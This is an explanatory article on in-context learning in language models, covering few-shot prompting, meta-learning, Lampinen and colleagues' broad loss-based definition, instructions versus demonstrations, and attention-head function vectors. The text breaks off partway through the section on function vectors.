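# The broad spectrum of in-context learning in language models, from worked examples to instructions, roles and exploration

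## What is in-context learning, and why was it first studied through examples?

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier parts of a sequence to predict or act better later in it, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). Researchers mostly study it in large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given the prompt `hello->bonjour, thank you->merci, goodbye->`, one of these models will very probably continue with "au revoir", though the prompt doesn't mention French or ask for a translation. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses this prompt to illustrate the standard case, in which a model infers a task from a few worked examples.

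### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. An English token is usually about a word long, but the German word "Trägheit" (inertia) takes three tokens. The model takes in the context and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A program then picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. For example, after `goodbye->` the program may pick "au", which makes "revoir" the likely next pick. The context is therefore everything in the current sequence that the model can still use, including its own output as well as the user's text.

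A neural network computes the probabilities. It consists of small units that multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and pass the results on. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token of some real text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. These adjustments reduce the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers then usually add post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant.

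Loss also measures how much a context helps. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model receives `goodbye->` with nothing in front of it. The next text could be a Spanish word, a definition, a synonym or a line of computer code, so the model gives "au" a probability of only 0.02, for a loss of about 3.9. With the two French pairs in front, the probability rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.2. The weights are identical in both cases, so the whole drop of 3.7 comes from the context. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the context changes only the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way from input to output.

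### GPT-3 and the three kinds of prompt

The ability became famous in 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion parameters. At the time, people usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which meant training its weights further on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of solved examples. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and varied the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained an instruction in words and no examples. A one-shot prompt added a single demonstration, meaning one input with its correct output. A few-shot prompt contained as many demonstrations as would fit into GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. By these definitions, `hello->bonjour, thank you->merci, goodbye->` is a very short few-shot prompt, with two demonstrations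 and no instruction.

How much the demonstrations helped depended heavily on the task. In one test GPT-3 had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", where stray symbols separate the letters. It succeeded 8.26% of the time zero-shot, 45.4% one-shot and 67.2% few-shot. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the same three figures were 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2%. The contrast is not very mysterious. Solved trivia questions do not contain the answer to the next one, so that answer has to come from the weights, and the demonstrations can do little more than settle what sort of answer the questioner wants. Hardly anyone writes words with punctuation wedged between the letters, so there the prompt has to supply most of the rule. (Brown and colleagues thought it unlikely that the training text contained this task, though they could not be certain.)

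Demonstrations did not help with every task. When GPT-3 was given words spelled backwards and asked to restore them, it got only 0.44% right, even with 100 solved examples in the prompt. This task is especially hard for a model that processes tokens rather than letters. But where demonstrations did help, they often helped larger models more than smaller ones, and this finding drew attention. It suggested that scaling up a model improved its ability to pick up a task from the prompt, in addition to any facts it had absorbed.

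Brown and colleagues originally used "in-context learning" to describe a model that receives an instruction, some demonstrations or both. Researchers later narrowed the term to learning from demonstrations.

### Learning in two loops

Brown and colleagues took their framework from meta-learning, often described as "learning to learn", in which a system trains on many tasks so that it can pick up new ones quickly. The framework has an outer loop, which runs across all of training and changes the weights, and an inner loop, which runs within one sequence and changes only the activations. For GPT-3, the outer loop is pretraining on a huge body of text, and the inner loop is whatever the network does as it processes a sequence such as `hello->bonjour, thank you->merci, goodbye->`. Brown and colleagues called the inner loop "in-context learning".

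Other researchers had built systems with the same division of labour well before large language models, and their experiments make the two loops easier to see. In *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) worked with images of handwritten characters. In each training episode, their network received a series of images from five classes of character and had to give each image its class's label. The correct label arrived one step late, alongside the next image. The researchers reshuffled the labels between episodes, so a character with label 3 in one episode might have label 5 in the next. Storing "this shape is a 3" in the weights would therefore have been useless. The weights could usefully store a procedure for holding the image in memory, attaching the label when it arrives, and looking the pair up when a similar image appears.

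After 100,000 episodes the researchers stopped changing the weights and tested the network on characters it had never seen. It labelled the first instance of a new class correctly 36.4% of the time, the second 82.8% and the tenth 98.1%. Human volunteers on the same task scored 34.5%, 57.3% and 92.4%. Blind guessing would give 20%, and both the network and the people seem to have beaten that on the first instance by avoiding labels that already belonged to other characters. A plain feedforward network, with no memory of earlier steps, still scored only 19.5% on the tenth instance. It was trained in the outer loop too, but it had no access to the context, so it had no inner loop for training to shape.

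*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to learning from reward. In the simplest task, a network chose between two slot machines, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. Each episode lasted 100 pulls and used a new pair of machines. The network received its last choice, the resulting reward and the trial number. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers froze the weights, and the network still learned which machine was better in each new episode. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms for such problems, but more than the mathematically optimal strategy. When the researchers trained the network without the reward input, it performed no better than chance.

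The idea predates 2016. Wang and colleagues credit the basic setup to Hochreiter and colleagues (2001), and cite Cotter and Conwell (1990) among earlier work on networks that keep improving at new tasks while their weights stay constant. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, a 2023 review, describes learning in such a network as happening in a simple forward pass, "by conditioning the model on an additional data-point". Adding `thank you->merci` to a prompt that already contains `hello->bonjour` is the same kind of step.

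Santoro, Wang and their colleagues designed the distribution of tasks so that only a network with a working inner loop could do well. GPT-3's developers instead trained it to predict text from the web and from books, some of which happens to repeat the same small task several times within a document. The model developed the ability to learn in context alongside its other abilities, although nobody had designed the training to require it.

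### Why theorists settled on input-output pairs

This accidental origin made GPT-3 hard to study. If it completes `goodbye->` correctly after two example pairs, it may have learned the rule from those pairs, or they may only have indicated that the task was French translation, which it had seen many times in training. About 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English, and nobody can list all the tasks that appear in hundreds of billions of tokens. There is also no agreed figure for how well an ideal learner would translate after two examples, so it is hard to tell how good a learner GPT-3 is.

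Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, got round both difficulties by dropping language altogether. They trained a small transformer (the network design behind current language models) from scratch on prompts of the form

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x_query

where the xs are random inputs and f is a function that the researchers drew afresh for every prompt. The model has to output f(x_query). With "translate into French" as f, "hello" as x₁ and "goodbye" as the query, this is the familiar prompt again. The format also permits an exact definition. A model M learns a class of functions in context, up to an error ε, if

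E[ℓ(M(P), f(x_query))] ≤ ε

where ℓ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference, and the average E runs over prompts P with randomly drawn functions and inputs.

In Garg and colleagues' main experiment, each input was a list of 20 random numbers, and the function f multiplied each number by a hidden coefficient and added up the results. The best possible method for this problem is least squares, which recovers all 20 coefficients exactly once it has 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores about 1. The transformer must have been computing something from the examples in the prompt, rather than retrieving a function from training. Its training had included 32 million sets of coefficients, but Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among them would leave an error of around 0.2.

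This setup appeals to researchers because they know the inputs, outputs and right answers, can generate as many fresh problems as the experiment needs, and can compare the model with a provably optimal method. Theorists have kept using it. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) still train small transformers on Garg's template, though they warn against treating their results as direct quantitative claims about frontier models.

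The template also fixed what many researchers meant by "in-context learning". Garg and colleagues use it to mean learning from input-output pairs, which they call the "standard notion", and discuss the more general sense of learning from a prompt in a footnote. A more exact name for their case is few-shot supervised learning in context, "supervised" because each demonstration includes its correct output.

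### Pairs as an analogy

According to Lampinen and colleagues, such a prompt works because its pairs are parallel. "Hello" relates to "bonjour" as "thank you" relates to "merci", and the missing item must relate to "goodbye" in the same way. An analogy problem such as Paris : France :: London : ? has the same form, since the solver has to find the relation between the first two terms and apply it to the third. A few-shot prompt gives several instances of the relation instead of one, which helps to rule out wrong guesses. `hello->bonjour` alone might mean "translate into French" or "give a greeting in some other language". Adding `thank you->merci` makes the second reading much less likely.

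The relation can be a list of arbitrary pairings or a single rule that covers every case. Santoro's character task uses arbitrary pairings, so a learner can label a new image only if it has already seen the label for that class. The French prompt, like one that asks for capital cities, relies on a rule, so the model can answer for an input whose output isn't in the context. Lampinen and colleagues treat both as the same basic problem of inferring a relation and applying it to a new instance, but grant that they require different reasoning and that a model may generalise better on one than on the other.

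### What the pairs leave out

Most people ask a language model a question, or paste in a document and say what they want done with it, without first giving pairs of example inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* found in 2025 that three-quarters of conversations concerned practical guidance, information or writing, and OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* shows that these uses were still the most common in 2026. Neither finding measures how many prompts contain demonstrations, but someone who wants advice about a leaking tap is unlikely to begin with three solved cases. The user's first message also usually follows a system prompt, in which the developer sets the model's task or role and its tone.

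Garg's format cannot include any of this. Without demonstrations, the prompt contains only x_query, a list of numbers with no hint of what to do with them. The best possible answer is then zero, because the hidden coefficients are as likely to be negative as positive. GPT-3, by contrast, could translate from English to French with an instruction and no demonstrations, scoring 25.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With 64 example pairs it scored 32.6. The pairs helped more from French to English, where they raised the score from 21.2 to 39.2. Still, even in this old base model, which had no post-training, a good part of the adaptation took place without any pairs from which to infer a relation. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that theory has concentrated on too narrow a case, and they propose a definition wide enough to include instructions, roles and much else.

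## What counts as in-context learning under the wide definition?

Lampinen and colleagues count as in-context learning any ability to use earlier observations in a sequence to make better predictions or decisions later in it, if the system acquired that ability by training on many sequences. Their definition does not mention input-output pairs. It is based on comparing the lowest loss a system could reach with access to the earlier observations and the lowest it could reach without them.

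### The inequality

At each time step t, a system receives an observation oₜ and produces an action aₜ. For a language model, the observation is the latest token and the action is a prediction of the next one. For Wang and colleagues' slot-machine player, the observation included the last reward, and the action was the choice of a machine. A hidden process determines which actions are good, such as the payout probabilities of the two machines or the fact that the person writing a prompt wants French. This process varies between sequences, which are drawn from a distribution D. A loss function L gives better actions lower scores.

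A policy π is a rule for choosing an action from whatever the system has seen, and π* is the best possible rule. Lampinen and colleagues call a task a non-trivial sequence task if

E_D[L(π*(oₜ, t))] > E_D[L(π*(o₁, …, oₜ))]

The left side is the average loss of the best policy given only the current observation and the time step. The right side is the average loss of the best policy given everything so far. (At least one version of the paper prints the inequality sign the other way round, but the accompanying text describes the policy with the past as the better performer, which settles the direction.) A policy given the past can ignore it, so the best such policy never does worse than the best policy without it. The task is non-trivial if having the past makes a lower average loss possible.

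### Pi, a remembered digit and a coin

Suppose that every sequence consists of the digits of pi from the beginning. The current digit isn't enough to determine the next one, since 4 follows the first 1 and 5 follows the second, but the time step is. The two sides of the inequality are therefore equal, and the task is trivial. This is why the policy without the past receives the time step. Otherwise the system would need memory just to track its position, and reciting pi would count as in-context learning even though no sequence contains anything new to learn.

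Suppose a random digit appears at the first step, four blanks follow, and the system must then name the digit. If it can't use the earlier steps, it has to guess, and its loss is ln 10, or about 2.30; if it can, its loss is zero. Lampinen and colleagues treat this as the minimal case of in-context learning, though they admit that it hardly looks like learning. They defend this by noting that a network trained on a version with continuous vectors (lists of real numbers) can store and reproduce vectors that were not in its training data, so it has learned a general procedure for remembering an item.

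A coin of unknown bias comes closer to what people usually mean by learning. Each sequence is a series of tosses of a new coin, whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before the first toss the best prediction is 1/2, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one). If the first toss lands heads, coins that favour heads become more plausible, and the best prediction for another head rises to 2/3. In general it is (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. The expected loss after one toss is therefore

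−(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3) ≈ 0.637

After two tosses, the system has seen two heads, two tails or one of each, with a probability of 1/3 for each outcome. The best predicted probabilities of heads are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the expected losses are 0.562, 0.562 and 0.693, and their average is 0.606. After ten tosses the average loss is 0.539. It approaches 0.5 but never goes below it, because even someone who knew the exact bias of every coin would face random tosses.

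If the latest toss counts as the current observation in the inequality, a policy without the past still has one toss as input. After two tosses, the comparison is between 0.637 with only the latest toss and 0.606 with both, so the task is still non-trivial.

A programmer could hard-code the formula (h + 1)/(n + 2) and get exactly these losses. Lampinen and colleagues require an in-context learner to have meta-learned its ability, so their definition excludes this program but includes a network that learns to compute the same fraction by training on millions of coins.

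### The kinds it brings together

The table lists kinds of in-context learning that fit the definition. Most come from Lampinen and colleagues' own survey of what language models and trained agents can do.

| Kind | What the context supplies | What the model must infer | What the model then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed recall | An item, then a gap | Which item to keep | Reproduces the item |
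| Few-shot supervised learning | Inputs with their correct outputs | The relation between input and output | Applies the relation to a new input |
| Following an instruction | A description of the task in words | Which task the words describe | Performs the task |
| Taking on a role | Signs of who is speaking or writing | How such a person would continue | Continues in that manner |
| Learning from explanations | Solved examples with reasons for the answers | Which features of the examples matter | Solves a new case |
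| Learning from unsolved problems | Problems without their solutions | The type of problem and the skill it calls for | Solves a further problem |
| Continuing a series | Past values | The trend, cycle or other rule behind them | Predicts the next values |
| Learning across several tasks | A succession of related small tasks | What the tasks have in common | Learns the next task faster |
| Exploration | The model's own actions and their results | Which actions work | Chooses a better action |

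In each row of the table, earlier context lowers the achievable loss, but the useful information reaches the model in different ways. A few-shot prompt gives the model answers whose pattern it can copy. A list of unsolved problems contains no answers, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it often works by cueing a skill the model already has. Exploration is the only row in which the model's actions partly determine what it observes. For example, if a model playing two slot machines never tries the second, even a long context will contain no information about that machine.

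### Measuring the fall in loss

Researchers were measuring in-context learning in a broad sense before anyone proposed the broad definition. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, calculated the loss at each position in a 1,024-token context. For a model of a given size, the loss fell as a power law with position, so each doubling of the position cut it by about the same proportion. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The LSTMs did just as well on early tokens but fell behind on later ones. Both had trained on the same text, so the gap probably reflects how well each design uses a long context.

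*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures in-context learning as a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text minus its average loss on the 500th. This score leaves out the easy gains from identifying the language and the type of document, which the model has mostly done by the 50th token. In models with more than one layer, the score jumped early in training from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A score of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, as a geometric average.

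After the jump, the score stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, and it was about the same in a tiny two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Similar scores don't mean that the two models are equally good at using context, because Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, well before the tokens the score covers. If a large model goes from a loss of 2.6 to 2.2 while a small one goes from 3.6 to 3.2 (invented figures), both score 0.4, although the large model is better throughout and had less room to improve.

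The score also doesn't show what the model took from the context. Olsson and colleagues looked at individual tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the jump. The models got much better at completing "Durs" with "leys", a name that had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". The average over many texts combines the effects of such copying, whether correct or not, with gains from topic and style and from any few-shot learning the texts require. Olsson and colleagues write that the measure "fails to isolate specific behaviors of interest".

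The score also doesn't match the definition, because the inequality compares two policies at the same step, whereas the score compares one model at two different steps. The later part of a sequence may be easier or harder to predict. For example, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan et al., 2020) found that an image model's loss is highest for the first pixels and near the centre of the picture, presumably because the subject is often in the middle. Halfway through, the model has more context than it had near the top edge and predicts less well, but its ability to use context hasn't declined. A cleaner test would keep the predicted token fixed and remove some of the text before it.

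### What the data reward and what a model learns

Both sides of the inequality involve the best possible policy, so the inequality describes a distribution of sequences, not any actual model. Lampinen and colleagues separately claim that training a model on any distribution that satisfies the inequality will produce some kind of in-context learning.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, put numbers on both parts. They write Hₙ for the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach from the previous n tokens, and Lₙ for the loss that a particular model reaches from them. Hₙ depends only on the text, and Lₙ can never be lower. As n grows, Hₙ falls, which is what makes text a non-trivial sequence task. For a collection of simple stories, the part of Hₙ that more context could still remove shrank in proportion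 to n^(−0.325), so each doubling of the context removed about 20% of it. For Wikipedia articles the figure was about 17%. (Nobody can calculate Hₙ directly, since there are far too many possible contexts. The researchers estimated it from the losses of well-trained models.)

How much of this a model can collect depends on how much text it has read. Words far apart are only weakly related, and a model can't learn a relation that is fainter than the random noise in its training text. For P tokens of training text, the noise is proportional to 1/√P. If the strength of the relation falls with distance as n^(−β), the two are equal at

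n = P^(1/(2β))

and this is roughly how far back the model can make use of tokens. If β were 1, a model would need a hundred times as much text to look ten times as far back. The theory matched the learning curves of small language models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained from scratch. A model with little training can thus have helpful words in its context, which an ideal predictor would use, and get nothing from them.

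In-context learning also depends on the network's design. Santoro and colleagues' feedforward network stayed at chance on data that rewarded in-context learning, because it had no memory. Lampinen and colleagues' claim therefore applies only to systems that can at least retain earlier inputs. They add that models that predict from the last few words adapt to context in a basic way that doesn't generalise interestingly, and that a model that can memorise its training tasks, or find a shortcut through them, may never learn to adapt to new ones.

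Even large commercial models can fail to use information in their prompts. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) asked Google's video generator Gemini Omni 1.1 to recolour pictures by an odd rule: the new red is the inverse of the old blue, green stays the same, and the new blue is the old red shifted halfway round its scale. The prompt stated the rule in full, so an ideal policy would have needed no examples. With only the written rule, the model did about as badly as if it had left the pictures unchanged. A single example added nothing to the rule, but it lowered the error in 31 of the 32 prompt layouts they tried with still images. An example output without its input helped nearly as much as an input-output pair.

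### Does the definition cover too much?

Almost any sequence that people care about satisfies the inequality, including text, video, music and weather records. By this standard, a model is learning in context when it uses "went to the river" to interpret "bank" as a riverside. If nearly everything a language model does is in-context learning, it's unclear what the term adds.

Lampinen and colleagues raise this objection themselves and have some sympathy with it. Their reply starts from a case they hope most readers will accept as learning, in which a text gives a definition that is truly new to the model and the model uses it to answer later questions correctly. They think it is a small step from there to a model that reads about unfamiliar characters, keeps track of which of them has which pet, and uses this to predict later words. They also have a practical reason for grouping simple cases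 with complex ones, since the abilities may share machinery, so that learning one could help or hinder another.

The reply is persuasive for the cases it describes, but it assumes that the definition and the characters are new, which the formula does not require. Suppose instead that half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. One toss now cuts the expected loss from 0.693 to 0.471, a far bigger drop than the one to 0.637 for the coin of unknown bias, even though the system only has to recognise which of two familiar coins it has. Choosing between the two meanings of "bank" is similar. The inequality therefore counts pure recognition as in-context learning, and the size of the drop in loss does not show how much the model has learned that is new. Lampinen and colleagues point out that Santoro's task also reused a small set of labels, and that such training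 can still produce a general ability. They accept, however, that choosing between word senses may not generalise to anything more interesting, and they want researchers to test how far each ability extends.

The wide definition excludes trivial sequence tasks, in which earlier items don't help with the current one. Sorting unrelated photographs into the same fixed categories is trivial because each photograph contains everything the classifier needs. Noughts and crosses against an opponent whose strategy never changes is also trivial, because the current board is enough. If the opponents differ, earlier moves become informative and the game is non-trivial. The definition is therefore not empty, but it is weak. It identifies data in which the past is useful, but it can't establish that following an instruction and continuing a number series have anything deeper in common. Only experiments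 can do that, for instance by testing whether training on one improves the other.

### Where a context begins and ends

The formula separates the current observation from earlier ones, so whether a model counts as learning in context depends on what counts as one observation. A model that predicts the third token of "Trägheit" from the first two is using context, but if the tokeniser had a single token for the whole word, there would be nothing left to predict. Similarly, if each token in the coin example held two tosses, then after two tosses the policy without the past would have both in its current observation. Both sides of the inequality would be 0.606, so context would give no gain at that step. Lampinen and colleagues accept that such borders are somewhat arbitrary, but they suspect that the difference between learning within tokens and across them helps explain why the choice of tokeniser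 affects a model's performance.

Test-time training, where a system trains on the test input, is at the other end of the scale. Given three solved puzzles and a fourth to solve, the system might run a few steps of ordinary training on the three, answer the fourth, and discard the changes to its weights. Earlier observations have improved a later prediction, as the inequality requires, but the weights changed, so the usual description of in-context learning doesn't fit.

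Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, argue that this difference is superficial. One of their examples is linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism by which transformers look up earlier tokens. For each token, the network computes a key k and a value v (both lists of numbers) and updates a matrix M:

M ← M + vkᵀ

The model looks something up by multiplying M by a query. Suppose M starts at zero, one token has the key (1, 0) and the value v₁, and another has the key (0, 1) and the value v₂. After both tokens, the columns of M are v₁ and v₂, and the query (1, 0) retrieves v₁. People normally class M with the activations, since it starts afresh with every sequence. But each token's update, which adds vkᵀ to M, is also exactly one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training weights. The loss is −⟨Mk, v⟩, which gets lower as the output for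 k lines up with v. Its gradient is −vkᵀ, so subtracting the gradient with a step size of 1 adds vkᵀ to M. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether M is a memory of the context or a set of weights in training.

Behrouz and colleagues sort the parts of a system by how often they change. In a transformer, attention adapts with every token, while the feedforward weights stay fixed after training. They define in-context learning as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, which they call "the most general definition." Under this definition, test-time training counts as in-context learning, though what the model learns disappears along with the context. Pre-training also counts, with the entire training set as its context.

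Lampinen and colleagues partly agree. They note that developers often pack several documents into one training sequence and let the model attend across them, so even where a context begins and ends can be a matter of convenience. A system that learned continually from an endless stream of data would not need to distinguish its present context from its past data. Current models, however, learn from context and from training data through different mechanisms, and transformers generalise differently from what they learned in context than from what they learned in their weights. That is a good reason to keep the condition that the weights stay fixed, without which it would be hard to say what was surprising about GPT-3.

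### Other uses of the term

The narrow meaning is still common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "in-context learning" for cases where a user's question comes with a few worked examples. Rød and colleagues define it as learning a task from a few demonstrations. Theorists still use Garg's format, as in *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025). This is sensible for a paper about error bounds, because a bound has to be stated in terms of something countable, and examples drawn independently from one distribution are much easier to handle than whatever a user might write.

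Hochlehnert and colleagues use both the narrow and the wide definition in one paper. Their introduction describes in-context learning as specifying a task through input-output examples, but their methods section adopts Lampinen's wider wording, "Adaptation to properties within a context, yielding lower loss". Their main experiments still measure only what the examples add to a fixed instruction. In a side experiment, they gave the video model Wan 2.1 a scene and tested which of three camera positions it rated as the most likely continuation. It was right 99.49% of the time. They could report this as in-context learning, rather than simply prediction, because they had adopted the wide definition.

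Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "context learning" to "in-context learning", which they associate with picking up formats and simple patterns. They use it to mean acquiring new knowledge from long, complicated material and then applying it. The contexts in their benchmark, CL-bench, average about 10,400 tokens, and one type of task is to judge cases under the complete legal system of an invented country. When they withheld the contexts, the model they tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. The model therefore needs the context for nearly all of them, so context learning in this sense easily satisfies Lampinen and colleagues' inequality. The new term is narrower because it covers only cases in which the knowledge is both unfamiliar and hard to extract, which the inequality doesn't distinguish from other cases.

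These differences can produce disagreements that are partly about what the term means. *Agentic Large Language Models* includes the claim that in-context learning emerges only in large models, originally at around 100 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues found it in models with two layers. Behrouz and colleagues deny that it is an emergent property and treat it as a direct result of having parts that adapt at different speeds, although they agree that doing it well takes good training. The first claim concerns useful few-shot performance by models trained on ordinary text, the second a fall in loss between two positions, and the third the structure of a network. Even under the narrow definition, the first claim must be restricted to models trained on ordinary text, because Garg and colleagues' small transformers learned functions from examples after being trained only on that task.

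## Is following an instruction the same process as learning from examples?

Two prompts can set a language model the same task with almost no words in common. One gives examples, pairing Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago and France with Paris, and ends with Egypt. The other instructs the model to map a country to its capital city, and also ends with Egypt. A good language model will answer "Cairo" to both. Lampinen and colleagues count both as in-context learning because each prompt makes "Cairo" far more probable than the word "Egypt" would on its own. This doesn't settle whether the model uses the same process in both cases or two different processes that produce the same answer.

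The two prompts come from *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025), which compares the models' behaviour and the mechanisms behind it.

### What a base model does with an instruction

GPT-3 could already translate from an instruction alone, though not as well as with examples. More recent base models do much better. Davidson and colleagues tested small open models on 50 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, translating a word or picking the animal out of a list. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, was given solved examples of each task and wrote a few hundred candidate instructions. The researchers kept the five that worked best for each model and task. The table gives average accuracy with those instructions and no demonstrations, and with ten demonstrations and no instruction.

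| Model | Base, instruction | Base, ten demonstrations | Post-trained, instruction | Post-trained, ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 74% | 77% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71% | 75% | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 82% | 73% | 84% | 77% |

With neither an instruction nor demonstrations, these models got between 7% and 17% right. A few words of description therefore gave the base models most of what they needed to do the tasks. Davidson and colleagues write that base models can learn from demonstrations but that following instructions requires post-training. Their own figures make the second claim look too strong, at least for tasks this easy.

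The comparison somewhat favors instructions, because few users try hundreds of wordings and keep the best five. The researchers also left out six tasks, including sentiment classification, because the generated instructions often failed to specify the form of the answer, which demonstrations show automatically. Finally, the prompt contained more than the instruction. It continued with "Q: Egypt" and "A:", which strongly hints to a text predictor that an answer comes next.

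The effects of post-training varied by model. In Llama 2, it raised accuracy with instructions by 19 points and accuracy with demonstrations by 6. The OLMo 2 base model was already good with instructions, and post-training improved its accuracy by about 5 points with demonstrations and 1 with instructions. Accuracy with demonstrations rose in all four models, which is at least mild evidence that the two abilities are connected. However, developers mix many kinds of data into post-training, and nobody controlled for that here.

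### When examples still earn their place

Demonstrations add little if a model already understands the request. *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images as well as text, found that post-trained models did well with no demonstrations, and that adding four or eight brought marginal gains or even slight losses. Base models gained much more, some by over ten percentage points.

Demonstrations can also lower a model's score. In one comparison in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), Llama 2 7B Chat scored 93.6% with no demonstrations and at most 88.7% in any of five few-shot conditions. The smallest Gemma 4 model in the comparison fell from 52.7% to at most 46.1%. Qwen2.5 72B rose from 89.1% to at least 99% in four of the five conditions. The larger model did not benefit every time, but the contrast is a reason to avoid any general rule that examples help or that they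 have become useless.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples did not substantially improve reasoning on school-level maths problems, and suggested that Qwen2.5 7B makes little use of them. Part of the evidence for the second claim is a map of how much weight the model gave to each earlier token, with little on the examples. The map covers one attention head in the last layer on one randomly chosen problem, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. Heads in earlier layers could have used the examples.

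Much stronger models still gain a great deal from examples when the prompt has to supply the rule. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested models on graphs whose nodes were named after fruit, where the task was to name the node two steps to the right. The researchers added an instruction to complete the pattern with one of the allowed words, and prevented the models from reasoning at length first. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations. Its scores were clearly lower when the researchers shuffled the sequence for the query, so it was not merely choosing fruits by elimination. GPT-3's punctuation puzzles and trivia questions showed the same contrast. Naming a familiar task is enough, but an instruction to complete the pattern doesn't specify the pattern, so the model needs examples to identify it.

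Lampinen and colleagues note that combining a description with examples often works better than either alone. That makes sense if the description identifies the task and the examples show the format and how to handle awkward cases.

### Explanations and unsolved problems

Some prompts fall between instructions and examples. In 2022, Lampinen and colleagues added an explanation after each answer in a few-shot prompt, and found that this could improve performance more than instructions or various controls did. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can use that text as intermediate steps. With these prompts, the model has to answer the new question first, so the explanations can help only by changing what it learns from the examples. For instance, if an example pairs "bat" with "animal", an explanation that the word can also mean a piece of sports equipment shows that the questioner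 chose one of two meanings.

*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) asked models to predict Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, and measured their performance by ROC-AUC. This is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Worked examples with machine-written reasons raised the average from 0.552 to 0.648, while asking the model to reason without examples gave only 0.563. In an analysis of one model's answers, the share that discussed neurological signs or delirium rose from 13% to 80%, and the share with a caveat about other illnesses rose from 1% to 40%. The examples evidently showed the model what to look for. But the experiment compares explained examples with no examples, so it can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the examples.

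A list of problems without solutions is closer to an instruction. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2024 that such a list can improve performance substantially. A page of unsolved integrals has the inputs of a few-shot prompt, but it conveys roughly that the task is to solve integrals. Lampinen and colleagues think such a list might help even with a task the model has never seen, if training has left only a few functions that someone would plausibly want to apply to those inputs.

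So there is no clean break in what prompts contain. The harder question is whether there is one inside the model.

### Attention heads and function vectors

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token, and each layer adds to the numbers in that list, partly through its attention heads. For the current token, a head assigns a weight to every token so far, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the current token's list. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. Heads are the only parts of the network that move information between tokens, so any information about the examples or the instruction that is present at the end of the prompt must have come through them.

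In 2024 Todd and colleagues developed a way to find attention heads that carry information about the task. They took few-shot prompts that the model answers correctly, recorded each head's output at the last token before the answer, and averaged it over 100 prompts. The prompts ask for the capitals of different countries, so averaging largely removes information about any particular capital and leaves what the prompts have in common.

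The next step needs prompts that look similar but don't reveal the task. Shuffling the answers does this: Japan now goes with Santiago and Chile with Paris. On such a prompt the model gives "Cairo" a low probability. The researcher replaces the output of a single head with its average from the good prompts, leaves everything else alone, and measures

score = P(Cairo, with the replacement) − P(Cairo, without it)

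If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.07 (invented figures), the head scores 0.02. Repeating this for every head and many tasks gives a ranking. The function vector for a task is the sum of the top heads' average outputs on that task:

v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₂₀

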